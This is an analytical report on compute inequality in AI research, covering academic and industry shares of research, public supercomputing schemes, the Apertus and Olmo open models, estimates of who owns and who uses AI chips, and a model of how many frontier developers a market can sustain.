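The choice to study small models is also not entirely free. A 2026 position paper, *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem*, argues that the concentration of computing power shapes which questions researchers ask. A student with four GPUs who studies small models may be following a real interest, adapting to a shortage of computing power, or both, and counts of papers cannot distinguish these cases.

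### The puzzle of public supercomputers

Company-only teams have trained most large models since 2017, yet the public sector still owned about 60% of the recorded performance of AI supercomputers in 2019. A lack of chips therefore cannot fully explain why universities did not keep up.

Incomplete records may be part of the answer. Governments usually announce their supercomputers, while companies have less reason to describe their clusters. If the records included every public machine but only half of the companies' capacity, the true public share would have been 43%. Many of the public machines also belong to national laboratories rather than universities.

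How owners divide machine time also matters. The 10,000 H100s intended for Swiss universities could train GPT-3 in about 22 hours if a single project had all of them. If 500 projects shared them equally, each would have 20 chips, and the same run would take 15 months. A company can reserve a whole cluster for one model, whereas a public centre has to serve many sciences and justify its choices to all of them.

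The design of public supercomputers is probably a smaller obstacle. Many were built for scientific simulations, which often need more precise arithmetic than neural networks do, but academic teams did train AI systems on them, including the poker program Libratus and the protein model ProtT5-XXL. The ProtT5-XXL run was still far smaller than the largest company runs, despite the team's access to a powerful machine. The team may have lacked machine time, engineers or interest in a larger model, but the published record does not show which.

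### Which causes can be told apart

Cost alone is enough to explain why universities have been absent from frontier runs since about 2020. Even a university with excellent engineers and a strong interest in large models could not have paid to train GPT-4.

It is harder to explain why companies took the lead between 2015 and 2019. Private data and a sudden loss of graduates fit the evidence poorly. Money for chips, engineering staff and commercial motive all fit it, but companies gained all three at about the same time. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases in which only one changed, such as a lottery that gave a large cluster to some university groups but not others. None of the studies above had such a case, so the claim that lack of money for compute started the academic decline is plausible but unproven.

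## What researchers outside companies can still do

Universities can't pay for a frontier training run, but a lot of AI research doesn't need one. Researchers can train a smaller model, study the parameters of a model that a company has released, or send questions to a closed model and record its answers.

### Four kinds of access

Only developers who train frontier models can experiment on frontier training. Suppose researchers want to know whether more computer code in the training data makes a very large model better at reasoning. The cleanest test is to train two models that differ only in their data. At the scale of Grok 4, training both would cost nearly a billion dollars. Even companies answer most such questions by training small models and extrapolating.

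A university group can train two versions of a small model and compare them, changing one aspect of training at a time to see how it affects what the model learns or memorises. Training two versions of the billion-parameter Pythia takes less than three weeks on a machine with eight A100s. The results may not hold at larger scale, however. GPT-3's smaller versions could hardly add three-digit numbers, so experiments on them could not have shown how the full model does it.

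Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, let researchers look inside a network they could not have trained. They can record the numbers that pass between its layers, alter some of them and check whether the answer changes. This helps identify which parts of the network produce a behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model, for example to test how easily this undoes its safety training.

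The largest open-weight models still need expensive hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters fits on two H100 GPUs, but one with a trillion needs at least 25. A typical academic has four GPUs. Storing the parameters at lower precision reduces the number of GPUs needed but can change the model's behaviour.

Researchers also can't learn much from the parameters alone about how a model acquired its abilities. If it answers an exam question correctly, they can't be sure whether the question was in its training text unless they have that text. A few projects publish their data, training code and copies of the parameters saved during the run. Researchers can then search the data for the exam question and test the saved copies to find out when in training a skill appeared.

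With a closed model, outsiders can only send inputs and study the outputs. That is enough to measure accuracy, bias or how readily the model gives dangerous instructions, and it lets researchers study the systems that most people use. But the developer may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the study. Large studies can also be expensive. The American Institute of Physics reports that one researcher at a Georgia Tech institute used up the institute's monthly ChatGPT budget of $1,000 in a day by switching from version 3.5 to version 4.

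Some companies have given researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Besiroglu and colleagues cite the academic programmes for GPT-3 and OPT-175B as early examples of "structured access", in which the developer keeps control of the model but lets approved outsiders examine it. No common standard existed for who qualified, what they could examine or how to prevent misuse.

### What companies no longer disclose

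According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal. Developers released 45 of the 2025 models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on the developer's computers. This was the most common form of release, followed by open weights without restrictions on use. Many developers therefore let outsiders study the finished model but not repeat its training.

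Companies were already less open with ordinary research code. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 papers from the NeurIPS conference that presented new models, 69 of which came with code. They fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of releasing code (the probability of release divided by the probability of no release) to the fraction of authors who work in industry:

log odds of release = constant − 1.52 × industry fraction + effects of year and team size

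All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, which is odds of about 4.4 to 1. In the model, going from no industry authors to only industry authors multiplies those odds by e^−1.52, or 0.22. That gives all-industry teams odds of about 0.96 to 1, a predicted release rate of 49%.

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the industry rate runs from about 19% to 80%, so the direction of the difference is much better established than its size. Release also became more common over the period, which ended in 2021. The secrecy around recent frontier models probably comes more from competition between their developers than from a general habit among company researchers.

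### Choice of topics

In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that research involving companies covers a narrower range of topics than academic research and concentrates on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. In *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), Houssard cites this among several studies that found AI research focuses on a limited number of tasks and methods, especially when done by company or mixed teams.

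A narrower focus can be reasonable if one method works much better than the others. The danger is that the method may later reach a limit when few people have been working on alternatives. A count of topics can't show whether the field has concentrated too much.

By one measure, academic teams have produced more novel AI research than company teams. Liang and colleagues scored each paper's novelty by how unusually its references combined earlier work. In 2020 the median score of academic teams was 2.8 times that of company teams. The difference remained after adjustments for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. Academics who worked with companies had more highly cited papers, but these mixed teams produced less novel work than purely academic ones.

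This is fair evidence that universities contribute work that companies would not do themselves. It does not show how useful that work is, since a paper with an unusual set of references can still present a bad idea. The novel papers may also reach companies slowly, because company teams disproportionately cite other company teams. The data end in 2020, before ChatGPT shifted much of the field to large language models.

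Houssard compared about 9,000 papers with public code in four areas of AI and found that purely academic teams still worked differently from teams with company authors. Mixed teams leaned towards companies' questions and practices, and their papers and code did better. Academics who want citations and widely used software therefore have a reason to join mixed teams, which may spread companies' priorities. But companies may choose to work with teams that are already successful, so the data do not prove that a company partner causes the success.

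### Scrutiny from outside

Besiroglu and colleagues argue that the loss of academic training runs also weakens scrutiny of AI. In their view, companies have too little reason to look for flaws in their own models, partly because customers and regulators struggle to judge the risks. Some harms, such as declining trust in online information, fall on people who are not customers, and a company that tests for longer may lose the market to a faster rival. Independent academics, especially those with tenure, can publish unwelcome findings at less risk to their careers.

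Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models with authors from universities and Google. They cite a press report that one of the Google authors lost her job over it. Google described her departure as a resignation.

Companies have a financial reason to find and fix faults in their models, and they can observe how the models behave with millions of users, which no university can do. Besiroglu and colleagues accept both points and doubt only that the incentives are strong enough. They do not measure how many flaws went unnoticed because academics lacked access, so the loss of scrutiny is a reasonable prediction based on companies' incentives and secrecy, not an observed result.

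Researchers' ability to scrutinize a model also depends more on access to it than on who trained it. After Google released BERT, researchers began studying what the model had learned and how it worked, a line of research nicknamed "BERTology". The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. Few of the groups doing this research would have had to train a model of BERT's size themselves.

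This arrangement lets companies partly decide what academics study. Academics can examine only the models that companies release, and a company may release a model to draw outsiders to problems it wants solved. Meta said it hoped that releasing OPT would help researchers reduce bias and toxic output. Such work can serve the public as well as the company, but a developer that expects embarrassing findings can keep its model closed. Open weights have preserved a good deal of outside research on language models in general, but have done much less to help outsiders scrutinize the closed models that most people use.

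### When computing buys research results

Until recently, a shortage of chips mainly limited AI research, but it now affects other fields too because AI agents can do some of their research. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

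The agents worked for 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. How many chips they needed depends on how many agents can share one. If each agent used between a tenth of a chip and a whole chip, the search would have cost between about $200,000 and $2 million at 2024 rental prices, not counting failed attempts. A large department could afford that once, but few mathematicians could request that much in a grant application. They would also need a model as capable as OpenAI's. Mathematicians used to need little equipment, so this is a new kind of disadvantage for universities.

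AI also helps people who work in small teams. In November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions to the equations can blow up with no outside force. Alpöge works at Anthropic, so their success is limited evidence of what a university group could do alone.

Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. Whoever is right, researchers who rely on a company's model now have to share unpublished ideas with a possible competitor. Running an open-weight model on a university's own machines avoids this problem if the model is good enough for the task.

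### Public and non-profit computing

Governments and foundations have responded mainly by buying shared machines. In the table, a GH200 is an Nvidia chip that combines an H100 with an ordinary processor, so it counts as about one H100-equivalent. Blackwell is Nvidia's next generation after the H100. The sizes given for Isambard-AI, JUPITER, Empire AI and Alps are from around their launches in 2024 and 2025.

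| Scheme | AI chips | Funding | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, United States | 1,360 H100-class chips in January 2026, plus older ones | Existing federal machines and company donations; $35 million for an operations centre | Researchers and teachers at US organisations |
| Horizon, University of Texas at Austin | 4,000 Blackwell GPUs in July 2026 | Nearly $500 million planned | US academic researchers |
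| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol | 5,448 GH200s | £225 million | British researchers and companies |
| JUPITER, Germany, part of the European Union's EuroHPC programme | About 24,000 GH200s | About €500 million | Researchers and companies in participating countries |
| Empire AI, New York State | 96 H100s in its first machine | More than $400 million, public and private | Member universities and institutes |
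| Alps, Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 10,752 GH200s | Mainly Swiss public money | Swiss researchers and their partners |

At peak speed, one of Horizon's GPUs equals about 2.3 to 2.5 H100s. The machines in the table therefore add up to roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of the world total at the end of 2025. Even if nobody else used JUPITER, the largest of them, it would need about 20 months to train Grok 4 at 40% of peak speed, more than twice as long as a run can usefully last.

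The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024 to give researchers time on federal and company machines. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimated that year that the pilot's machines equalled about 5,000 H100s. (At the peak speed of the fastest H100s, the figure is closer to 3,800.) But Summit, an older supercomputer due to close in October 2024, made up 87.5% of that capacity, and the machines also served other programmes. CSET multiplied the hours allocated on each machine by its peak speed and got 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for all projects combined. That total, which assumes the machines always ran at full speed, is less than 1% of the computation used to train Grok 4.

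*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the pilot's federal machines for January 2026, which include 1,360 H100-class chips at five sites. The pilot also offered access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and to cloud computing from Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park. Contributions from Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's cloud services were "on pause", which shows the risk of depending on donations.

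Applicants submit a proposal of under three pages. Reviewers assess proposals about once a month, and successful applicants hear within three months. Applicants must work at an eligible organisation in the United States, finish within 12 months and make their results openly available. Reviewers also consider whether a team has experience at a similar scale, which puts newcomers at a disadvantage. A separate start-up scheme partly makes up for this by offering up to three months on one machine, with a decision within two weeks.

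NSF reports that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, or about 320 a year. If they had shared the 1,360 chips equally, with no other users, each project would have had about four chips for a year, the number a typical academic already has. The machines are more useful to people who have fewer, and to the few projects that get a much larger share.

NSF is now turning the pilot into a permanent service. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations centre, which will run a national portal, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. The money is for staff and services rather than large numbers of chips. A separate NSF programme will spend $100 million on state and regional centres.

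Much of the new federal capacity will come from Horizon. TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) reports that the machine's GPUs are already running, in the first of two phases. The project had received $247 million by February, according to The Daily Texan (2026).

Long-term funding for NAIRR itself is less certain. The CREATE AI Act would establish it in law. Senators reintroduced the bill in April 2026, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) lists the House version as passed by the full committee. The act would not by itself provide money. The Computing Research Association warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that without new appropriations NSF would have to pay for NAIRR from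 its existing budget, and that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap.

Britain allocates time on its machines in fixed blocks. UKRI, the national research funding agency, has one route that offers 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard-AI or a second machine, Zenith, for use within three months, the equivalent of four or five chips running continuously. A larger UKRI route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered up to 150,000 hours over six months, or about 34 chips. Training GPT-3, a frontier model in 2020, would take about 220,000 hours, which is more than the largest of these awards but less than two days of Isambard-AI's full capacity.

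EuroHPC also distributes time through competitive calls, and it charges nothing for work intended for open publication. Empire AI limits access to its members, so other New York universities cannot use it. All these schemes must choose between giving many projects a little computing time and giving a few projects a lot.

### Apertus and Olmo

Switzerland used part of Alps for one large project. In September 2025, the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. The rule of six gives its training compute:

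6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This public project used about 1.3% of the training compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest known run, and 20 times as much as GPT-3 took. If the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year, the 80-fold gap with Grok 4 puts the project about 2.7 years behind the leading companies, measured by compute alone.

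At 40% of peak speed, the run would take about 4.4 million GPU-hours. Renting that much computing would cost about $9 million at 2024 prices, excluding staff and earlier experiments, which is cheap by the standards of frontier developers. The run would need 440 times the GPU-hours in the smaller British award but less than 5% of what Alps can provide in a year, so a public centre can train a large model if it is willing to give one project that much time.

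The Apertus team published its model's training data and code along with the parameters, so other researchers can check what the model was trained on, which they can't do with most open-weight models. The data includes text in more than 1,000 languages. Companies have little reason to serve many of these languages, because few paying customers use them.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, publishes the data, code and intermediate parameters of its Olmo models. Stanford HAI attributes Olmo 3.1 Think's good results to careful data selection and the removal of duplicates. The model can match Grok 4's scores on a few benchmarks without being as capable overall. In 2025, NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2 for open models for science, with slightly more than half coming from Nvidia. So even the leading nonprofit developer relies partly on a company that profits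 from demand for chips.

### What public money should buy

The case for public frontier training is that it would let researchers answer questions they can't answer with any other kind of access, because only a developer can vary how a frontier model is trained and publish the results. A public developer could also guarantee that its models stay open, whereas a company may stop releasing its models at any time. Besiroglu and colleagues add that a national facility can buy and maintain hardware more cheaply than many separate universities can.

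A public laboratory would struggle to train the largest models on present budgets. Grok 4's training run alone cost about as much as the whole planned budget for Horizon. If the laboratory split its spending between experiments and final runs as OpenAI did in 2024, it would need several billion dollars for each model the size of Grok 4. It would have to spend more every year to keep up, and a single late or failed run could leave it with an outdated model.

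Besiroglu and colleagues would rather give public computing to work that companies are likely to neglect. Their examples are research on how large models work, safety and security, models for unprofitable uses such as neglected tropical diseases, and risky ideas that could lead to new methods. NAIRR follows this advice only in part. One of its six research priorities mentions interpretability, security and trust, but most of the others concern the use of AI in science.

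Even a university with 10,000 H100s can't inspect a closed model's parameters without the developer's permission, so Besiroglu and colleagues also recommend standard rules for structured access and independent audits of developers' safety claims. Both depend more on agreements with companies, or laws that compel companies to cooperate, than on hardware.

Other remedies cost even less. *Machine Learning Community Must Treat Compute Inequality as a First-Class Research Problem* proposes that conferences create benchmark categories for low-compute methods, require comparisons with lightweight models and standardise how papers report their computing and energy use. The paper also argues that cheaper hardware and occasional cloud credits will not solve the problem on their own. The proposed conference changes would reward good work on small machines, but they would not show what happens inside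 the largest models.

At present budgets, public funders can probably achieve more by paying for audits, research on neglected topics and fully documented models of Apertus's size than by trying to match the leading companies. The 2026 results in mathematics strengthen the case for also spending some of the money on inference, so that scientists can use large teams of agents without a company's backing. The main weakness of this strategy is that it depends on companies releasing strong open-weight models. If they stopped, publicly trained models would become much more valuable, and governments would have a better reason to pay for larger training runs.

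## Who owns and who uses AI computing power

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power but rents much of it to other companies, including competitors. OpenAI uses perhaps 10 to 15% of the chips in operation and owns almost none. How concentrated computing power appears therefore depends on whether one compares companies with the public sector, the largest owners with everyone else, or the developers that use the chips with the firms that own them.

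### Companies and the public sector

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They included systems that used AI chips, stood on a single campus and, when they started up, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer. They counted a system as private if a company owned it and as public if a government body or a university did. Companies' share of total performance rose from just under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The rest had mixed ownership or substantial government funding.

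In 2019 the leading system was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which had about 28,000 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. By March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. The largest known public machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cost about $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance. Governments tend to build only a few such machines for research, while a large technology company may build dozens because it both trains models and serves millions of users.

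The public sector lost share even though its computing power grew quickly. Epoch AI calculates that the total performance of public systems grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private systems 2.7-fold. Starting from 60 units of public and 40 units of private computing power, six years of such growth give:

public: 60 × 1.8⁶ ≈ 60 × 34 ≈ 2,040

private: 40 × 2.7⁶ ≈ 40 × 387 ≈ 15,500

private share: 15,500 ÷ (15,500 + 2,040) ≈ 88%

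Public computing power would thus grow 34-fold while its share fell from 60% to 12%, leaving a private share of 88%. The recorded private share is lower, at 80%, partly because the calculation ignores mixed ownership. Without the mixed systems, the recorded share is 80 ÷ 95, or 84%. Small errors in the growth rates can explain the rest of the gap. If public computing power had grown 1.9-fold a year, the calculated private share would be 85%.

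A greater concern is that the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. It includes about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Since governments publicise their machines more than companies do, the true public share in 2025 was probably below 15%. If the dataset included every public system, the public share of the world total would be only 1.5 to 3%. The same bias affects the 2019 figure, so the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

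The size threshold also rises as the leading system gets larger. By March 2025 it was equivalent to about 2,000 H100s, so a machine like Empire AI's first, which had 96 H100s, would be far too small to count.

### The five largest owners

Pilz and colleagues do not compare individual companies because their coverage varies too much between companies. Epoch AI's ownership dataset is better suited to this because it starts from chip sales and so includes chips in unannounced data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An Epoch AI newsletter post on the same dataset gives about two-thirds, up from about 60%, so the exact share is uncertain by a few percentage points.

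Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million. CoreWeave, the largest cloud company specialising in AI, had about 850,000, and xAI had about 550,000.

Google's and Amazon's own chips add considerably to the concentration. The five hyperscalers own only about 60% of the computing power in Nvidia's chips, but until the end of 2025 Google and Amazon kept essentially all the chips they designed, renting them out instead of selling them.

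Buyers rarely say how many chips they own, so Epoch AI combines several kinds of evidence. For Nvidia's chips, it estimates total sales from the company's revenue and prices, then divides them among customers. For example, financial analysts attributed about 9.5% of Nvidia's 2024 revenue to Meta. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's total revenue, so Meta's share of data-centre sales was about 11% (9.5 ÷ 0.88).

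If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia would have received a smaller part of Meta's investment budget than the year before, even though Meta was spending heavily on AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised its estimate to about 13%. It then checked that the hyperscalers' combined share was consistent with Nvidia's statements that large cloud companies bought about half of its data-centre products.

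Hyperscalers also pay about 5 to 10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. If they make up half the market and receive a discount *d*, a dollar buys them more chips than it buys the average customer by this factor:

(1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

The result is 3 to 6% more chips, which Epoch AI adds to their totals.

These methods are reasonable for the five companies as a group, since Nvidia's statements limit how far the total can be wrong. The division among the five is less reliable, especially for Oracle before 2025, when few analysts covered it. CoreWeave is easier to check because it publishes its power capacity and sells little except AI computing. Epoch AI's estimate of CoreWeave's chips implies revenue of about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion the company reported.

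Epoch AI defines ownership loosely. For example, it credits the Colossus 2 data centre to xAI, although outside investors own part of it. Most estimates count chips from the time their maker records the sale, which can be months before the chips are running.

The comparison ends with the last quarter of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finished its figures for early 2026. Much may have changed since then. If computing power grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the yearly rate Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, chips sold that year will provide more than 60% of the computing power available at the end of it.

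Two developments could have lowered the hyperscalers' share, though it may not have fallen, because the hyperscalers were also increasing their investment by about 70% a year. Nvidia said customers other than hyperscalers led its data-centre growth in the quarter ending January 2026. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs that it will own itself, and Broadcom, which makes them with Google, expected to deliver about a gigawatt's worth in 2026. That is roughly 600,000 chips, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s, and more computing power than CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025.

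Dozens of smaller cloud companies own many of the remaining chips. Some of these companies take part in "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects to increase a country's own computing power. Such projects accounted for 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Governments promote them, but companies generally own the chips, so a national AI programme can increase the private share of computing power.

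### What the leading developers use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power, all American, probably used less than half between them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives separate estimates for each of the five, covering research, training and inference. It does not yet cover Chinese developers.

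| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

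The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. With its share of the server and network, an H100 draws about 1.45 kilowatts. A GB200, from Nvidia's next generation, draws about 2.09 kilowatts and counts as 2.53 H100s. Epoch AI infers from Nvidia's sales that OpenAI had about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer one. That mix provides about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

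1,900 megawatts × 945 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

Adjusting for older chips and other factors lowers the estimate to 1.74 million. If OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts included cooling and other building systems, the true figure could be little more than a million. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely, partly because an estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 is 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million figure.

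The other estimates involve more guesswork. Anthropic's relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI may have had reasons to shade the number. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the 3.42 million H100-equivalents that Google probably had in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, which includes business customers' use of DeepMind's Gemini models. Epoch AI attributes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half to DeepMind:

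3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

The equal split comes from Google's finance chief, but the two percentages are largely Epoch AI's judgement. DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be between a third and two-thirds.

The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, more than the 17.1 million in Stanford HAI's report, but many of these chips were not yet running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in operation, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only about 12 million were in operation, and the share rises to 51%. But the longer delay would also have left Google and Meta with fewer working chips for their laboratories, which reduces the share to about 47%. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the chips in operation,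 though the ranges in the table are wide enough that this could be wrong.

Meta and Google use some of the remaining computing power to run large models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. At Meta, these models may use about half of the company's AI computing power. Other chips serve smaller developers and customers who run open-weight models, or are used for work on images, biology or robots. The hyperscalers' 71% share of the world's chips therefore overstates how much computing power goes into the most capable language models.

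### Why the developers' share may rise

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and both rates continued. Their share would grow by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

The two companies' combined share of the supply would reach 47% after three years and 84% after five. These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, because the companies could no longer grow faster than chip production as their share approached 100%.

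Spending figures suggest that Anthropic's share, at least, continued to rise in 2026. Josh You of Epoch AI calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending on computing. Higher rental prices explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, cites Anthropic's expansion to argue that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the first thing that slows the leading developers.

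A developer with fast-growing revenue can also take over chips that someone else was using. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre xAI had built for its own models, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Such deals have limits, because other customers have already reserved much of the world's cloud capacity under long contracts. Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Once the leading developers used most of the supply, continuing to quadruple their computing power would require that investment to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks investment could grow that fast only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

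### Renting from competitors

Several of the cloud companies that rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic also develop competing models. Google supplies Anthropic while selling Gemini to the same kinds of customers, and SpaceX rents out Colossus 1 while training its own models on Colossus 2. A contract protects the developer until it expires, when the owner can raise the price or give the chips to its own laboratory. The ownership figures therefore show who can decide where chips go after contracts expire, and the usage figures show who can train and run large models now.

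Both developers have reduced the risk by adding suppliers. OpenAI, for which Microsoft was once the exclusive cloud provider, also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave and has signed agreements with Google and Amazon. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the computing commitments in a draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing, which could reach $750 billion in the coming years:

| Supplier | Amount |
|---|---|
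| Broadcom, for TPUs | More than $160 billion |
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda, two smaller cloud companies | Up to $86 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |
| Still in negotiation | Up to $150 billion |

Other cloud companies account for the remainder. No supplier has as much as a quarter of the total, but Anthropic depends on Google for more than its Google Cloud commitment, because Google also designs the TPUs that Broadcom sells. The Broadcom and Google Cloud commitments together come to at least $271 billion, or 36% of the total. When Anthropic buys TPUs instead of renting them, no cloud company can reclaim them at the end of a contract.

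The owners depend on the developers too. OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer. CoreWeave received 45% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 from one customer and 20% from another, and Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. A cloud company that has built data centres for one developer would struggle to replace that income quickly, which gives large developers some bargaining power.

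### Chip makers and countries

Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total, and Google's TPUs made up almost a fifth. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supports and invests in smaller cloud companies so that a few hyperscalers do not dominate the market for its chips. Manufacturing is more concentrated than design, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main AI chips of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. A disruption at TSMC would therefore affect nearly every large owner of AI chips, including those that design their own to depend less on Nvidia.

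About 75% of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded in March 2025 was located in the United States, and about 15% in China. Systems in the United States totaled 850,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. China's recorded share peaked at about 40% at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that peak was real or a result of their low coverage.

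Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. This figure excludes chips that reached China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates those at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025, which would raise China's share to between 6% and 13%. Chinese companies can also legally rent American chips in other countries. ByteDance, for example, rents chips from Oracle, which count as American because Oracle owns them.

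## Whether high fixed costs leave only a few developers

The cost of training might limit how many companies develop leading models. Concentrated ownership of computing power does not by itself limit the number, because developers can rent chips. A developer pays for training once, however many customers the model attracts, and serving one more customer costs little by comparison. Average cost therefore falls as sales grow, so a company with few customers cannot match the prices of a company with many.

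Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that economies of scale could eventually leave the market to a handful of companies, or even one. Yet they describe the market of late 2024 as fiercely competitive. GPT-4 had no close rival in September 2023, but by November 2024, 16 developers had models that users rated above the original GPT-4.

### How many firms a market can hold

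A developer has two kinds of fixed cost. Pre-training is the larger, and adapting the model to a particular use, such as medicine, adds a smaller one. Inference costs grow with sales:

average cost = fixed costs ÷ units sold + inference cost per unit

AI developers benefit from economies of scale, but less than ordinary software companies do, because inference costs rise with sales. Inference made up about 28% of Anthropic's spending in 2025. If Anthropic had sold twice as much with no change in its other costs, its spending would have risen by 28% and its cost per unit would have fallen by 36%. With a product that cost nothing to copy, its cost per unit would have fallen by 50%.

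A simple model turns this into a number of firms. Suppose *N* identical firms sell the same product and each decides how much to sell. Let *a* be the highest price that any customer would pay, *c* the cost of supplying one more unit, and *b* the amount by which the price drops for each extra unit on the market. When no firm can gain by changing its own output:

output per firm = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*b*(*N* + 1))

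price − *c* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*N* + 1)

Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

profit = *V* ÷ (*N* + 1)², where *V* = (*a* − *c*)² ÷ *b*

*V* measures the size of the market, and a monopolist would earn a quarter of it. A firm stays only if its profit covers its fixed cost *F*, so:

*N* ≤ √(*V* ÷ *F*) − 1

For a leading developer, *F* is the yearly cost of staying at the frontier, which includes experiments and staff as well as final training runs. In the table, *V* is an illustrative $400 billion a year, at which a monopolist would earn $100 billion.

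| Fixed cost per firm | Firms the market can hold | Profit of each before fixed cost | Profit of each if one more entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 19 | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $10 billion | 5 | $11.1 billion | $8.2 billion |
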